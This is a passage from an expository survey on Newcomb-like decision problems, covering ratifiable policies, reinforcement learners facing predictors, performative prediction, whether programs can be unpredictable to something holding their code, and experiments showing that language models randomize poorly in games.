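The ratificationist can reply that a buyer should be able to randomize in a way that makes even his choice to randomize unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that one might as well declare Newcomb-like problems impossible or irrelevant, because the buyer is claiming to be unpredictable in every way that matters.

The reply works only if the seller is likely to mistake a buyer who tosses a coin for one who has made up his mind. If she makes this mistake with probability m, the coin is worth 1.50 × m − 1, which is positive only if m is above two thirds. Using one coin to decide whether to toss another doesn't help, since the seller punishes anyone whose choice depends on a chance device, and his still would.

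Alternatively, the buyer could use several sets of probabilities instead of one, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Both purchases then look bad, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better under every set of probabilities. But he turns down two bets when he knows that at least one of them will win, which some philosophers consider irrational. He also earns nothing, whereas the unforeseen coin would have earned him at least $0.50.

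### Staying undecided

Schwarz's 2021 blog post *More troublesome sequential choices* argues that the loss comes from a version of CDT nobody should hold. Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer rank the boxes by the beliefs he holds before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version on which the buyer's choice should be best by the beliefs he holds when he makes it. Neither taking a box nor leaving passes this test, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will resolve, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. He also does better than an evidential decision theorist who refuses to buy.

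This is right about a seller who cannot foresee how an undecided buyer will choose between the boxes. But such a seller predicts his choice correctly at most half the time, and the Adversarial Offer stipulates that the seller is right 75% of the time. The buyer in Schwarz's case therefore profits because the seller lacks the stipulated accuracy, as she also would if he chose by flipping a coin.

Schwarz also considers a seller who does foresee how the tie will break. As with Death, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. An undecided buyer who ends up taking a box loses $0.25 on average, though at least one box looks worth $0.50 to him. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but also understands the view that rationality gives no guidance here. On that view, it makes sense to pay on Monday if, for some reason, you expect to buy a box on Tuesday.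 Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be, but denies that CDT ever recommends the purchases that together guarantee a loss.

Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose you took A. If you are about to keep it, B probably contains $100, so swapping looks $40 better. If you are about to swap, A probably contains the debt and B nothing, so swapping still looks $40 better. Swapping is ratifiable and keeping isn't, so you will most likely end up $60 poorer. An evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even. The options aren't tied at this second stage, so indifference gives you no reason to toss a coin.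 Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem because the predictor has filled the boxes in a way that disadvantages people who follow CDT.

### Learners in Newcomblike environments

The buyers so far reasoned about a single offer. A program could instead meet the same predictor thousands of times and learn from the results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more reward, performs in such cases.

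One example is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving might prevent enough accidents to be worth the extra travel time. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and everybody knows it, people start cutting the cars off. The reward for a careful maneuver therefore depends on how the car usually drives as well as on the maneuver itself.

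In a standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state of the world and the reward depend on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let both also depend directly on the learner's policy, which is the probabilities it assigns to its actions. They call the result a Newcomblike decision process. Their version of Newcomb's problem uses the mirroring rule with smaller prizes. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing yields 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing yields 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise.

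A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Two-boxing yields 5 more on average than one-boxing whatever p is, so the estimates come to favor two-boxing. A learner that settles on two-boxing gets 5 per round, but it would have gotten 10 if it had always one-boxed.

### Why learners settle only on ratifiable policies

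Suppose a learner settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues assume that it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate for that policy. If another action were better than one it still takes, the estimates would eventually reflect this, because the learner occasionally tries actions it has given up, and it would drop the worse one. Every action it still takes must therefore be the best available, given how the environment responds to the policy. This is ratifiability again, with the policy as the decision and each action as an act drawn from it.

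The experiments matter because, if the estimates have to be accurate only for actions the learner keeps taking, it follows only that those actions pay equally well. Always one-boxing meets this weaker condition, because a learner that never tries two-boxing never finds out that it pays 5 more. Such a learner could do better than one that experiments and finds this out.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. Bell and colleagues prove this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria. The proof matches each policy with the policies that would be best if the environment kept responding as it does to that policy. Because the response is continuous, at least one policy is among its own matches, which makes it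 ratifiable.

There can be several ratifiable policies, and some may be poor. Suppose you play a game against somebody who draws their action from the same policy as you. The payoff is 2 if you both pick a, 1 if you both pick b, and 0 otherwise. The three ratifiable policies are to always pick a, to always pick b, and to pick a with probability 1/3. Their average payoffs are 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively.

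### When learning never settles

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. One common design, the epsilon-greedy learner, usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally picks one at random. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner always strongly favors one city, so it can't settle on that policy, and if it keeps experimenting, it can't settle on any other.

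The learner therefore alternates between the cities. When it favors Damascus, Death goes there, its estimate for Damascus falls, and it switches to Aleppo. Over many days it may spend about half its time in each city, but this hardly protects it, because in this model Death knows the current policy, which on any given day is nearly certain to pick one city. A learner that rarely experiments almost never survives, while one that tossed a fair coin every day would survive half the time. The seller of the Adversarial Offer could exploit an alternating buyer in the same way if she knew which box he currently favored.

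A softmax learner can do better. It gives every action some probability but favors those with higher estimates, and this preference strengthens as a setting called the temperature falls. When two estimates are almost equal, the learner can keep mixing between the actions even at a low temperature. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3. Over thousands of simulated runs, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. Near-indifference protects the agent here because the learning rule turns tiny differences between its estimates into the right odds.

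This doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but a softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that the learner almost surely never settles. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses your own probabilities, if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their simulations, learners drifted from one move to the next, and epsilon-greedy learners cycled more and more slowly. The ratifiable policy of mixing evenly would lose 3 points per round on average. Always playing rock would draw every round, but paper looks better against an opponent who always plays rock.

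### Does continuity rule out the punishing seller?

A seller who leaves both boxes empty for any randomizer responds discontinuously. She fills B2 if the buyer is certain to take B1, but fills neither box if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that he will do something else. The existence proof doesn't cover her, so she can leave the ratificationist with no acceptable option.

To see that the jump is responsible, suppose she can't read the buyer's probabilities and just runs two independent copies of him. If the copies do the same thing, she fills the boxes according to that forecast, and if they differ, she leaves both empty. Her response is now continuous, as it is for any predictor that relies on a fixed number of independent runs. Let a be the probability with which he buys each box, so that he buys nothing with probability 1 − 2a. A box is full if both copies choose the other box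 or both choose nothing, so buying it is worth

3 × [a² + (1 − 2a)²] − 1

This is zero when a is about 0.237. A buyer who takes each box with that probability, and leaves about 53% of the time, has no reason to change his policy. This is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns him nothing on average, the same as always leaving. If he instead chose the policy with the highest average payoff, he would take each box only about 10% of the time and gain an average of 19 cents per offer.

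Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic in many cases for a similar reason. Even an environment with access to a program's source code may be unable to work out the program's exact probabilities, but it can always estimate them by running the program repeatedly. This argument is reasonable for a predictor who cares about the probabilities. But a punishing seller who only wants to know whether the program ever uses a random-number generator might find out by reading the code.

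Against the strict seller, the buyer can still get as close to a ratifiable policy as he likes. If he buys B1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves, the seller recognizes that he is randomizing and puts nothing in either box. The buyer's best option is then to leave, and his policy does worse than that by only a tenth of a cent on average.

A learner that experiments would end up in about the same place. Because its experiments make it a randomizer, the boxes are always empty, every purchase loses $1, and it learns to leave. As the experiments become rarer, it settles on never buying. This policy isn't ratifiable, since the seller would fill both boxes for a buyer who was certain to leave. The learner's estimate for buying stays at −$1 and never becomes accurate, because buying would gain $2 under the policy it settles on. This doesn't contradict the theorem about where learners settle,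 because the theorem assumes continuity, which fails here. Without continuity, a learner can settle on an unratifiable policy and be better off for it.

### Later work on learners

Computer scientists studying performative prediction have arrived at the same ideas. A bank's credit model, for example, changes what applicants report, and the bank then trains its next model on those reports. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended this to policies that change both the rewards and how the environment moves from state to state. A stable policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is very close to being ratifiable.

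Discontinuity causes the same problem in performative prediction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the true value is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and a learner that retrains on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

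Letting the learner draw at random from several models restores stability. A mixture counts as stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. The theorem doesn't require continuity, only that the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the example, mixing the predictions 0 and 1 evenly isn't stable, because always predicting one half would have had a quarter of the squared error. Mixing one half with a number barely above it is very nearly stable.

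This kind of randomizing doesn't hide the learner's choice from the environment, which responds to the model the learner actually drew. A buyer who drew "take B1" or "take B2" from a hat would gain nothing if the seller filled the boxes after learning which slip he drew. The mixture gives the learner a stable strategy to settle on, but doesn't make the learner harder to exploit. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to turn a stable mixture into a single stable model when the environment's response is smooth enough and the learning problem is well-behaved.

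In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) finds that mixtures aren't always enough when a task has several steps. In Mandal's example, the learner has to survive a series of stages, choosing between two actions at each, one safe and one risky. The environment chooses which is safe so as to make the learner's policy do worse. If there are two stages and the risky action is always fatal, a learner that tosses a coin at each stage survives a quarter of the time. If the environment makes each action the safe one half the time, a learner that stuck to one action throughout would survive half the time. But when a learner adopts this plan, the environment makes that action the risky one. Mandal proves that no mixture of policies is stable against all such alternatives. The problem doesn't arise with only one stage, so it doesn't affect the Adversarial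 Offer.

A stable policy can also be worse than others the learner could have adopted, as two-boxing is. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) designed a learner that aims for the best policy. It tries slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves in the direction that raises the total reward. In the Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues, the average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of one-boxing, so this learner moves toward one-boxing even though two-boxing gives 5 more whatever the prediction. Chen and Huang prove that their method works if the environment responds smoothly and a term that rewards randomness in the policy is strong enough relative to that response. A seller who punishes the slightest randomizing doesn't respond smoothly, so the proof doesn't cover that case.

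The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also compares whole policies, including mixed ones, and finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. But in its Newcomb test, the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it did not have to learn how the predictor would respond.

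## Can a program make itself unpredictable to something that has its code?

The seller of the Adversarial Offer has to guess how a buyer thinks. If the buyer is a program and she has its code, she can read how it decides and run it before she fills the boxes.

### Running the program in advance

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that how a deterministic program reasons doesn't affect whether it can be predicted, because a copy with the same input gives the same answer. The predictor must know the input and finish running the copy before the boxes have to be ready. It knows the input if the program reads only a description of the boxes, but a program that also checks tomorrow's weather is harder to predict, though no harder than the weather itself.

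Adding a pseudorandom generator doesn't change this if the predictor knows the seed. *Cheating Omega* therefore warns that its two-flip plan requires real hardware and that a simple algorithm won't fool an advanced predictor.

The predictor may not even need to run the generator. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, gave language models a generator's code and a seed, and had them work out the result in writing, with no way to run code. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, got exactly the right digit 97.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 94.3% of the time. (The models struggled with a generator for bell-shaped distributions, which required them to multiply very large numbers.)

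### Secret seeds and hardware noise

A program can keep its seed out of the code, but this helps only if the predictor can't get the seed some other way. If the program stores the seed in memory before the prediction, a predictor that copies the memory gets the seed too. The program could instead take its seed from the clock at the moment it chooses. But if the clock counts milliseconds and the predictor can narrow that moment down to a hundredth of a second, only about ten seeds are possible. The predictor can run the program with each of them, and if nine lead to one-boxing, it can be 90% confident of one-boxing, whatever odds the program was meant to have.

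Code that looks random can still produce deterministic output because of the environment it runs in. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw random numbers. The models called a standard random-number function without setting a seed, which is normally fine. But the environment kept no state between requests and probably started each time from the same fixed seed, so the draws became deterministic. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time solved this for those that followed the instruction, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Even then, requests sent at almost the same moment could produce certain numbers more often than others.

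Hardware noise, such as a quantum coin flip, avoids these problems because the result doesn't exist yet when the predictor examines the program. However, the code still shows how the program will use the noise. If the program is written to one-box when a random number is below 0.75, the predictor knows p exactly. Using noise to choose p as well doesn't help, because a mirroring or threshold predictor needs only the overall probability. A punishing predictor needs only to know that the program will use the noise, which the code also shows.

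### Doing the opposite of the prediction

A program might be able to escape prediction without any noise, by working out what the predictor will forecast and then doing something else. This idea gives a short proof that no predictor can be right about every program. Suppose P is a deterministic predictor that reads any program's code and, after a finite time, answers either "one box" or "both boxes". Now write a program D that does the following:

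1. Run P on D's own code.
2. If P answers "one box", take both boxes. If P answers "both boxes", take one.

Whatever P answers about D is wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and a similar one shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

D needs its own code, which is easy to arrange, and either P's forecast or a way to reproduce it. Reproducing the forecast takes P's code and enough time to run it. If P works by running D to the end, it runs a program that runs P, which runs D again, and so on, so P never answers. A working predictor has to stop this loop. Suppose P stops after a million steps and outputs a guess. If D can run for two million steps, it can compute P's guess and do the opposite. If D can run for only half a million, it runs out of time before P answers and has to take some default action. P can then run D to the end and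 forecast the default correctly.

Philosophers had a version of this dispute about people. In 1965 Michael Scriven argued that someone determined to defy predictions would be unpredictable in principle, because that person could repeat the predictor's calculation. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the predictor and the defier can't both have enough time to finish.

Computing time also decides games between programs. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors with no random function, the same time limit, and full access to each other's code. One of them could repeatedly put a number through a cryptographic scrambling function until its time is nearly up, then use the result to choose a move. If the calculation has no shortcut, an opponent with the same limit doesn't have time to repeat it and respond, but an opponent with slightly more time would win every round.

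A predictor can also protect itself by randomizing. If P uses a hidden coin, D can calculate only the probability of each forecast. D can still hold P to being right at most half the time by doing whatever P is less likely to forecast, but D can no longer make P wrong every time.

Defying the predictor makes its forecast wrong, but it isn't a good way to make money in Newcomb's problem. If P forecasts one-boxing, D takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If P forecasts two-boxing, D takes only the empty box and gets nothing. If P guesses two-boxing whenever it runs out of time, D would be $1,000 better off always taking both boxes.

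### Agent simulates predictor

An agent that cares about money and knows the forecast therefore seems to have good reason to take both boxes, whatever the forecast is. But this leads to a problem that goes back at least to a 2011 forum post. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects discussions of it. In this problem, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor from start to finish. The predictor has too little to run the agent, but it can reason about the agent in general terms.

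Once the agent has run the predictor, it knows what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both. The predictor can figure this out without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have gotten $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves a version of this for programs that search for mathematical proofs. One program can search all proofs, however long, in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other can search only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, a standard set theory that is stronger than Peano arithmetic. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but Peano arithmetic can't do the same for ZFC.

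Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

Suppose the agent uses ZFC and Omega uses Peano arithmetic. The agent's search is limited, so Omega can write out every step of it and prove what the agent will do. The agent can prove that Omega will predict correctly, and therefore that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It can't first find a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both boxes, Omega would have foreseen this and left the box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false. So the agent takes one box and gets the million.

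Now suppose the agent reasons from the axioms of Peano arithmetic and Omega from those of ZFC. The agent can search for longer than Omega, so it can prove what Omega will forecast by writing out Omega's steps. But its axioms are too weak to prove that the forecast will be correct. If Omega forecasts one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If Omega forecasts two-boxing, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from two-boxing, so it still takes both. Omega can prove within its length limit that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same pair of results for programs that can consult hypothetical devices that determine whether other programs ever stop.

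A commenter on the Alignment Forum post noted that the losing agent doesn't know that Omega's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that this agent proves one-boxing would lead to $0 and never proves it would lead to $1,000,000.

The agent would do better if it decided to one-box before running the predictor, or ran the predictor and ignored the result. But an agent that always takes the best action given what it knows has no reason to ignore the result. This resembles the causal decision theorist's difficulty with the two-flip plan, where the agent needed a way to bind its later self. Here extra computing power makes the problem worse, because it lets the agent run the predictor, and knowing the result gives it a reason to take both boxes.

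### A language model's probabilities

Language models are programs too, but they often give different answers to the same question. At each step, the model uses its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A separate routine called the sampler then draws one of these tokens. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, and at temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely token. A model that answers with a single token is playing a mixed strategy, and anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities.

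Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of every possible answer for 18 series of open models asked to give a random integer. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, so an answer of 1 isn't confused with the start of 17. For integers up to 100, it takes at most 200 short runs of the model. Ansari checked the method against 5,000 actual answers from a small model. The most likely number had a calculated probability of 57.9%, and the model gave it 58.7% of the time. The most extreme model was Google's gemma-3-4b-it, which gives 17 with a probability of 99.96% when asked for an integer from 1 to 30 with the word "Answer" already filled in at the start of its reply.

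Answer probabilities are harder to calculate for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because each one is an average over every line of reasoning the model might produce, and there are far too many to list. Ansari had to turn off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which otherwise almost never start their responses with a digit. But a predictor can still estimate the probabilities by running a reasoning model many times and counting its answers. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of p will usually be within about three percentage points, which is enough for a threshold predictor unless p is close to one half.

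### Reproducing the model's choice

For outcome foresight, the predictor needs the sampler's seed as well as the probabilities, and it has to reproduce the model's calculations exactly. Using the same weights and the same question doesn't guarantee the same calculations.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

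The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds the result each time it adds two numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one demonstration, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals depending on their order. The number of requests a server handles together affects how it splits up the additions, so the answer to your question can depend on how many other people are using the server. People often blame the parallel parts of a graphics chip, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

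Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions doesn't depend on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the system, and one test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the approach.

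Server load is a source of randomness that ordinary users can't predict, but the company that runs the server can remove that randomness.

Rounding is also an odd source of randomness, because it affects the choice only when the model's leading options are almost tied, and the model doesn't control the odds. Ansari ran the same models on two kinds of hardware. At temperature zero, the most likely number was the same in 117 of 125 comparisons, and the other 8 gave entirely different answers. Rounding may matter more for models that reason at length before choosing, since a single changed token can change the rest of the reasoning.

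At ordinary sampling temperatures, someone without the seed can't predict individual draws. A language model on a company's server can therefore make choices that are effectively random to outsiders. But to use a mixed strategy, the model also has to choose each option with the right probability.

### Asking models to randomize

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate requests for each probability. When they asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 2% of the time. All eight models they tested behaved roughly this way, nearly always giving whichever answer was supposed to be more likely. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

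A model like this couldn't carry out the two-flip plan from *Cheating Omega*. If you told it to one-box with probability 0.75, it would one-box almost every time. A threshold predictor would still fill the box, so the model would get the million but miss nearly all of the extra $250. The predictor wouldn't need the weights, since it could read the instruction.

Models come closer to the requested odds when they make several choices in one reply, but they do so by correcting for their earlier choices. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers with a 15% chance of "1" each time, most models usually gave exactly one "1". With independent draws, this would happen only about 35% of the time. An opponent who had seen the "1" could be fairly sure that the remaining answers would be "0".

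Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found similar behavior in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They made each request 200 times. GPT-4o answered heads 85% of the time when asked to toss a fair coin, 42 78% of the time when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, and 7 97% of the time when the range was 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 more than half the time. When asked to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it always answered A, although it could describe the distribution correctly. Jang and colleagues calculate that, for some requests, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

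The results also depend on how you ask. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 spread its random integers fairly evenly when asked in English, but its choices collapsed completely when asked in Chinese. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, drawing 1,000 numbers for each, either all in one reply or in separate requests. According to Ansari, the two methods gave different results.

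### Why tuned models randomize badly

Much of the problem seems to come from instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. Ansari compared 15 pairs of models before and after this training, and in every pair the tuned model's random integers were less uniform. The share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 14.5% to 26% in the pair that changed least, and from 13.5% to 96.6% for gemma-3-4b. The tuned models don't share a favorite number, and the original model's preferences are a poor guide to what its tuned version will pick, so a predictor has to examine the particular model.

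Jang and colleagues found that the model OLMo-2 got worse at sampling with each of three stages of this training. A Qwen model that instead received a lot of additional training on code did not get worse.

Yang and Zhang think the likely cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer, which discourages models from varying their answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues found a similar decline in a Mistral model whose developers say they tuned it to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

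### Playing against an opponent

Being predictable hurts a model more when somebody wants to exploit it. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to guard four servers by choosing one to inspect, and told them to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit them. An attacker who learns the model's habits will attack the server it inspects least. If the model follows the instruction, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the attack would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the models' actual choices. Even the newest model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was at 99.9%.

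Guarding the servers required only that the models follow stated odds. In most games, players also have to work out the odds for themselves. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested both abilities in six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models played a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Here is one version of the game, with the first player's prize followed by the second player's:

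| | Second player chooses Left | Second player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| First player chooses Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

The first player should choose Top half the time, because any other odds would give the second player a reason to favor Left or Right. Changing the size of the $80 prize doesn't affect this, since the second player doesn't receive it. But when the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same ratios between prizes, 96% of human subjects chose Top.

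If both players randomize correctly, the first player wins $18.75 on average. An opponent who knows that the first player chooses Top 95% of the time will always choose Right, which lowers the average to $10.50.

When Foster reduced the largest prize to $20, nearly all of the models picked whichever option the instructions listed first. Foster had reversed the order in half of the requests, so the models chose Top and Bottom about equally often overall, but anyone who could see the instructions could have predicted their choices.

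In a separate task without an opponent, Foster gave the models odds ranging from 1% to 99%. None of them followed the odds reliably on their own, and showing them their previous choices didn't fix this. They did much better when they could request a random number between 0 and 1. In matching pennies, though, most models remained exploitable even with access to random numbers. A random number helps a model follow the odds it has chosen, but this doesn't help if it has chosen the wrong odds.

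Models may also not realize that they should randomize. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested this with a game based on a Chinese story about a horse race, in which the best strategy against a strong opponent is to be as random as possible. Weaker models played deterministically regardless of instructions. Stronger ones could be prompted to randomize, especially when told that it was the equilibrium strategy, but they stopped doing so against weaker opponents. That can be sensible, since a predictable opponent can be exploited, but it is risky if the opponent is only pretending to be weak.

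### How people compare

People are somewhat predictable too. The online rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention won about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws, but it would have won only half against players who randomized perfectly. Programs and researchers can look for patterns in how people change their moves between rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for example, sorts moves by whether the player repeats the last move, switches to the one that beats it, or switches to the one that loses to it.

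Ansari cites studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of its answers. The human figure comes from asking many people once each, while GPT-4o's comes from asking one model many times with no memory of its earlier answers, so the figures don't show that a person is more random than GPT-4o. Nobody can erase a person's memory after each answer, but a person tested that way might say 7 every time.

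People seem to randomize better when they play this kind of game often and for high stakes. Foster cites research that tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who do, come closer to the ideal odds than laboratory subjects.

### Random strings

Models are much better at using randomness than at producing it. When Gu and colleagues included a random number in the request, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to choose evenly among ten digits. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts and checked where the number fell. When the models had to make up the number themselves, they again favored the usual digits.

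Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found that models can randomize better without outside help if they are told to write a random string of characters first and then use it to make their choice. The models often convert the characters to numbers, add them up, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

Adding up many characters removes most of the bias in any one of them. Suppose there are two options, and the model chooses according to whether the total is odd or even. Suppose also that each character's number is odd 80% of the time, independently of the others. With a single character, the model would make one of the choices 80% of the time. With ten characters, the total is even with probability

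(1 + 0.6¹⁰)/2 = 0.503

so the choice is almost perfectly balanced. Characters that a model writes aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation can still produce nearly even odds if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable from those before it.

They tested the method on five models. The table shows how far the models' answers were from the requested odds when asked for heads 30% of the time and tails 70% of the time. The scores use a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

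| Source of the answers | Plain request | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |

A pseudorandom generator scored 1.9, because even correct odds rarely produce exactly 30 heads in 100 tosses. A model that answers tails every time scores 117.3. The gains were smaller for a fair coin, and QwQ-32B, whose answers were already split almost evenly, did slightly worse with the string.

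Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all the previous moves, but the model couldn't. When the model chose freely, it lost consistently. Telling it to choose at random helped, but it still had habits that the programs could exploit. When it used random strings, its average score was close to zero, about what perfect randomizing would achieve.

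These opponents saw only the model's past moves. A predictor with the weights and the sampler's seed could reproduce the string and then the choice, barring rounding differences. Misaki and Akiba found that models write more complex strings when they reason for longer, even at temperature zero. This may confuse an opponent who looks for patterns, but at temperature zero there is no seed to keep secret, and a predictor who can repeat the calculations exactly will get the same string.

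## Does randomizing pay when the other side can read the probabilities?

A program with a good source of randomness can keep its next move secret, but anyone with its code can still read the odds it uses. How much this matters depends on the reader's goals. Newcomb's predictor has no stated goals, only a rule for filling the box. Game theorists usually give the reader payoffs and assume that it responds in whatever way maximizes them. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment before choosing.

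### Newcomb's problem as a Stackelberg game

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the following game, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower chooses Left | Follower chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

This is Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs. Up means taking both boxes, and Down means taking only the opaque box. Left means leaving the opaque box empty, and Right means filling it. The large prize is worth 2 and the small one 1, and the predictor earns 1 for a correct forecast.

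The follower is rewarded only for predicting correctly, so it follows the threshold rule, as before. If the players choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower chooses Left and the leader gets 1. A leader who visibly commits to Down gets 2. If the leader instead commits to Down with probability 0.51, the follower's best reply is still Right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the probability of Down falls toward 0.5.

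The leader has to commit to the odds. If it tosses the coin first and commits to the result, the follower sees it and the leader can't get more than 2. This is the difference between a predictor who knows p and one with outcome foresight.

At exactly even odds, the follower is indifferent. Game theorists often assume that it then favors the leader, but if it chooses Left instead, the leader gets only 0.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this problem is typical. When payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader almost surely has a single best commitment, which is either pure or unstable. "Unstable" means that the follower has an equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can usually avoid the tie, and lose almost nothing, by moving slightly away from the cutoff. But the closer it stays to the cutoff, the smaller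 the follower's mistake has to be to seriously harm the leader.

### When showing the odds costs nothing

These ties don't hurt the leader in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each of the follower's best replies leaves the leader with the same amount.

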